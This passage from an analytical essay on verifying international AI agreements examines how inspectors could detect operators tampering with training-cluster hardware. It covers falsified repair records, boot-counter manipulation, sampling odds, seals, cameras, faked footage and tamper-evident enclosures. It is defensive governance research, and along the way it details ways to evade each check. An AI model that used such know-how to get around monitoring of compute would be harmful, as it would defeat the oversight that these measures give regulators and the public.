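The parts an operator keeps may not be the ones it removed. A dead accelerator can't sign anything to prove its identity, so the operator could keep a working one and hand over a broken one labeled with the working one's serial number. The maker's shipping and returns records might expose the swap if the maker knows where the broken one came from. Keeping removed parts also delays warranty returns, though the accelerators would fill only a few shelves.

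Random checks fail if the operator has time to prepare. With a week's notice, it could restore a few altered nodes to their recorded state. The inspector should therefore choose the nodes on arrival, using a random draw that the operator can't influence. Even then, the operator could alter a node after one audit and restore it before the next.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest unscheduled checks in which an export official asks a chip's owner to send in a randomly chosen chip within 24–48 hours. The short deadline would help show that the chip was still in the country. An inspector could also demand an accelerator from the cluster halfway between audits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending the owner a replacement from a reserve stock, and each request would add another swap to the records.

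### The counter needs an independent list of boots

If the operator writes the only list of boots, it can always make the list agree with a node's boot counter, because it can read the counter too. Suppose the counter was at 120 at the baseline and is at 127 at the next audit, and the operator's log lists seven boots. The operator could have logged six boots, started the node once more in secret, and then added a seventh entry to match the counter.

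An append-only log makes this harder but not impossible. The operator must add the false entry before sending the inspector that day's log head, but it knows when it is about to start a node in secret and can write "reboot after accelerator error" at the time.

The check becomes useful when the inspector has a list separate from the operator's log, which the signed reports in step 3 provide. If a reset count is missing from that list, the inspector can tell that a boot produced no report, whatever the operator's log contains. The operator could avoid the gap by letting the secret boot produce its normal report, but then the inspector would know when it happened and which firmware started.

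A physical change can go undetected even when the set of reports is complete. If a technician shuts down a node, swaps in an altered memory module and restarts the node, the counter goes up by one, as after any reboot, and no signed report covers the module.

There are also many honest boots to account for. On Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois, Cui recorded one type of accelerator error about once every 1,979 node-hours, and staff had to reboot the node to clear it. A 90-day interval has 2,160 hours, so at that rate the example cluster would have

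1,250 × 2,160 / 1,979 ≈ 1,364

reboots from this error alone, or about one per node. Meta's experience suggests fewer. The interruption rate that Salpekar and colleagues report would give 259 interruptions over the same period, 78% of them from hardware failures, and not all would involve a reboot. Firmware updates would add more boots in either case.

If network faults prevented a report after 1% of the 1,364 reboots, the inspector would have about 14 gaps to investigate even if the operator had tampered with nothing. Genuine faults can also keep a node out of service for a long time. In one incident on Delta, 23 hours passed between the start of a node's withdrawal and the end of its reboot, which is long enough for an operator to open a node and alter it.

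### Honest swaps and false alarms

Few operators publish their rate of honest replacements. Avellar and Grunewald cite Cui's study of 1,056 A100 and H100 accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which runs Delta. Staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year, or roughly five accelerators. This is better evidence than an assumed rate, but training clusters probably wear out their accelerators faster, because Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time and its newly installed H100s about 20%.

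A rate of 5% a year is a reasonable heavier case. It falls within the range of one to nine replacements per 1,000 accelerators a month suggested by the records of working training clusters. At 5%, the example cluster would have

10,000 × 0.05 × 90 / 365 ≈ 123

replacements between audits. The next table compares the two rates, assuming that technicians misrecord 2% of replacements, for example by typing a wrong serial number or naming the wrong node. The 2% is a guess.

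| | 0.45% a year (measured on Delta) | 5% a year (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements in 90 days | 11 | 123 |
| Expected mismatches from honest mistakes | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one such mismatch | 20% | 92% |

A mismatch is unusual enough at the lower rate to deserve a full investigation, but at the higher rate an inspector should expect two or three even without any tampering.

The inspector has to resolve each mismatch individually, for example by finding the part with the mistyped number, because ignoring small numbers of mismatches would let the operator hide swaps. If the inspector raised an alarm only at six or more mismatches, an honest cluster with 123 replacements would trigger it at about 4% of audits, but the operator could make two or three undeclared swaps and usually stay below the limit.

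Counting mismatches can't detect a carefully falsified replacement, because the inventory still matches. To find one, the inspector has to examine the removed parts and repair records.

### How many inspections are enough?

Suppose the operator falsified five of the 123 declared replacements, and that an inspection always exposes a false one. If *N* is the number of replacements, *k* the number falsified and *n* the number inspected, the chance that the inspector misses all the false ones is

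*P* = C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 55 inspections, *P* is 4.8%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. With only 11 replacements, the inspector could simply examine them all.

Undeclared alterations are much harder to find because they could be in any node:

| What the operator has hidden | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
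|---|---|
| 5 falsified replacements among 123 declared | 55 replacements |
| 5 altered nodes among 1,250 | 563 nodes (45%) |
| 50 altered nodes among 1,250 | 72 nodes |
| 125 altered nodes among 1,250 | 29 nodes |

Sampling is therefore good at finding large violations but poor at finding small ones. An operator that misuses 1,000 accelerators by altering their nodes has to alter at least 125 nodes, and an inspector could probably find one of those in a few days. An operator that needs only a few altered nodes, perhaps to copy a model out of the cluster, is much more likely to escape detection.

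These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every alteration in the nodes examined. If an examination detects an altered node only half the time, the inspector must examine about 90% of the nodes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five altered nodes. If it detects one less than 45% of the time, even examining every node won't give that chance. A quick look inside the chassis could easily miss a small implant that often.

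Repeated audits help if the alterations stay in place. An inspector who examines 125 nodes has a 41% chance of including at least one of five altered nodes. Over four audits with a new random sample each time, the chance rises to 88%.

Aarne and Petrie make a similar calculation for newly manufactured devices. If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and a batch contains 1,000 compromised ones, the chance of testing at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At the same sampling rate, the chance reaches 95% when the batch contains about 3,000 compromised devices.

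### What proposals for verifying AI development expect of the hardware

Some proposals would build most of the protection into the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the monitored chip that Aarne and Petrie's inspection scheme depends on. A second processor, called a guarantee processor, signs claims about what the AI chip does. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently. An inspector could then treat a valid signature as evidence that nobody had opened the enclosure.

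Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless it receives a firmware update about every three months. In the example cluster, almost every device's measurements would then change between audits, and the inspector would need the new reference values before each update.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting the links between accelerators so that outsiders can verify which components are connected in a cluster. This could make it harder to swap a device secretly, because the replacement would need keys that the other devices accept. Their workshop left protecting against physical attacks by states as an open research problem.

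Ansari argues that hardware can be useful without withstanding every attack. A state might edit the circuits of a few chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering. Of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's feasibility study, physical inspection is ready now, a chip registry needs more engineering, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees still need research. Physical inspection can't provide the continuous monitoring that inspectors lack between audits.

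Other proposals rely more on people. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to ensure that declared chips don't leave. They argue that such access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They expect most of the technical approaches they reviewed to need years of development, but think one version of the guarantee processor could take less than two years to design and test and could fit existing chips.

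In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use external devices such as network taps and power sensors, and three use whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The researchers expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

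The human layers could help especially with false repairs. A technician who removed a working accelerator knows it worked, and the person who packed it for shipping may know too. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but the programmes' success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

Physical access is common across these proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include inspections of suspected violations, five include tamper-proof cameras and four include checks built into the chips. In their judgement, which is not based on a test, a combination of these measures, with a complete shutdown as the last resort, would be technically sufficient for known facilities.

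### Continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They can't repeatedly measure all the nuclear material in a country, so after checking a container they may seal it and point cameras at the storage area. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage has no gaps, they can still rely on the earlier measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge. If someone has broken the seal or a camera has failed, they may have to measure the material again.

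The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world, according to agency figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. The draft would require continuous on-site verification of declared AI chip clusters. According to its commentary, this would probably need a combination of cameras, inspectors and mechanisms inside the chips.

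For a training node, continuity of knowledge would extend the baseline to the parts that can't sign reports. An intact chassis seal would be evidence that the board and the 32 memory modules are still the ones the inspector examined. The seal wouldn't reveal a firmware change made over the network, so the inspector would still need signed measurements.

The nuclear comparison is weaker for repairs, because technicians have to open training nodes, while a container of spent fuel can stay closed for years.

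### Seals

Sealing each node would require 1,250 seals, about 5% of the number the IAEA uses worldwide. Any repair inside the chassis breaks the node's seal. The operator could wait for an inspector to open and reseal the node, or make the repair alone, in which case the inspector would have to examine the whole node again.

The capacity lost while nodes wait for repair depends on how often they fail. *ReviveMoE* cites an IBM hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month. If that percentage refers to servers, about 75–188 of the 1,250 nodes would fail in 90 days. If every failure required someone to open the chassis and nobody did so until the next audit, 6–15% of the cluster would be out of use by then. If a witness visited weekly, no more than about 15 nodes would typically be waiting. A permanent witness would have one or two repairs to watch each day, which seems manageable for a cluster worth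 hundreds of millions of dollars.

If the only repairs were the 11 accelerator replacements implied by Delta's rate, the operator could leave the affected nodes sealed until the next audit and lose less than 1% of the cluster. But network cards, drives and cooling parts also fail, and technicians often open a node just to reconnect something.

Attackers can sometimes open a seal and restore it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that an operator could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators undetected. Combining several kinds of seal and tamper protection would make this even harder.

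### Cameras

A camera records who opened which rack and when without stopping repairs, so the inspector can compare the footage with the declarations. The footage could make the boot counters much more useful. If a node reboots while nobody is near its rack, the reboot probably doesn't conceal a part swap, so the inspector could concentrate on reboots that happened while someone was there.

A technician's back may still block the camera's view of the chassis, and footage from the aisle can't identify a chip or reveal a firmware change. If the technician takes the node to a repair bench, the footage is continuous only if cameras cover the route and the bench.

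Operators could also falsify the video. Avellar and Grunewald worry about AI-generated footage that shows a compliant facility. They recommend giving each fixed camera a secret key to authenticate its footage and placing it in view of at least one other camera. The inspector could also ask staff to perform unscripted actions during a live session. Another option, borrowed from nuclear verification, is a laser curtain, which combines video with laser scanners to detect movement across a boundary, so an operator would have to deceive both systems at once.

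Cameras may record things the operator has good reason to keep secret. Aarne and Petrie want the video to show whether anyone tampers with the cluster, but not what the cluster is computing. A view of the racks from the aisle might satisfy both sides, but a close view of a technician's screen probably wouldn't.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a student report that summarises the main verification options, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) adds that the cameras themselves must reveal any tampering and that inspectors must check them on site. Sophisticated attackers may still get around the cameras.

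### Enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone broke in. A tamper-responsive one also responds to the break-in, for example by erasing the device's keys. Petrie and Aarne think the tamper-evident kind is enough for checking past use if inspectors can examine the devices, and that it would probably be simpler to build because it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

They also describe an enclosure that could work as a remote seal. A conductive mesh in its wall has electrical properties that differ slightly from one enclosure to the next, and the device derives its secret key from them. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign reports. The inspector could check the seal from a distance by asking for a signature. However, deriving the key may take seconds, and an attacker might read it while the device is using it.

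Frequent repairs are a bigger problem for enclosures than for cameras. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could reopen an enclosure after closing it, and the chance of a failure inside rises with the number of accelerators it holds:

| Accelerators in one enclosure | Average time between replacements at 0.45% a year | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 years | 20 years |
| 8 | 28 years | 2.5 years |
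| 72 | 3.1 years | 3.3 months |

These times cover only the accelerators, and other parts inside would need repairs too. A small enclosure around each accelerator would let technicians replace everything else without opening it, but it would leave the board and memory modules unprotected. A large one around a rack would protect them all, but technicians would have to open it often.

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside the enclosure so the system can tolerate failures without being opened. This is easier in a rack where every accelerator connects through central switches than in Google's TPU layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat for each Nvidia B200 without giving an attacker a way in through the cooling system.

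Existing products are a limited guide. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest physical-security rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Researchers had broken a similar, older IBM device, and Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best current enclosures. They couldn't estimate the cost of compromising each additional device.

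### Could an inspector rely on records alone?

Records cover every node rather than a sample, cost little to collect, and don't require an outsider to enter a building full of trade secrets. An operator who reports a false repair may also have to make the report agree with evidence it doesn't control, which becomes much harder over hundreds of repairs.

The records also don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that random audits of a register recording who is responsible for each advanced chip would probably be enough to find evidence of diversion, because a data centre capable of training a leading model needs so many chips. This argument fits the sampling figures, but it depends on the audits as well as the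 register.

Without physical checks, the records have serious weaknesses, because silent implants, memory modules with false identities and invented failures can all leave every document consistent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a chain-of-custody system could become "symbolic" without routine and credible verification. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness against chip smuggling, remote video as medium and on-site inspection as high. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the same order is plausible for training nodes.

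An inspector who trusts the operator's intentions and worries only about intruders could reasonably rely on the records for 90 days. I would be much less comfortable relying on them if the operator were hostile, but a modest number of physical checks makes a big difference.

Even good physical checks apply only to nodes that the inspector knows about, and an operator with an undeclared cluster has little reason to alter a declared one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The same could happen with AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the facilities housing only 15% of the total.

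### Trials

None of these proposals reports a trial of such a protocol on a training cluster. Baker and colleagues say the remaining work includes running pilot programmes, having outside teams try to defeat the technology, and designing tamper-proof server enclosures.

An operator could trial the protocol on existing hardware by running it on a few hundred nodes for 90 days while a separate team secretly altered five of them and falsified several repairs. The results would replace some guesses in the calculations, such as the 2% of misrecorded swaps, the share of boots that produce no report, and the assumption that an inspector recognises an altered node on sight.
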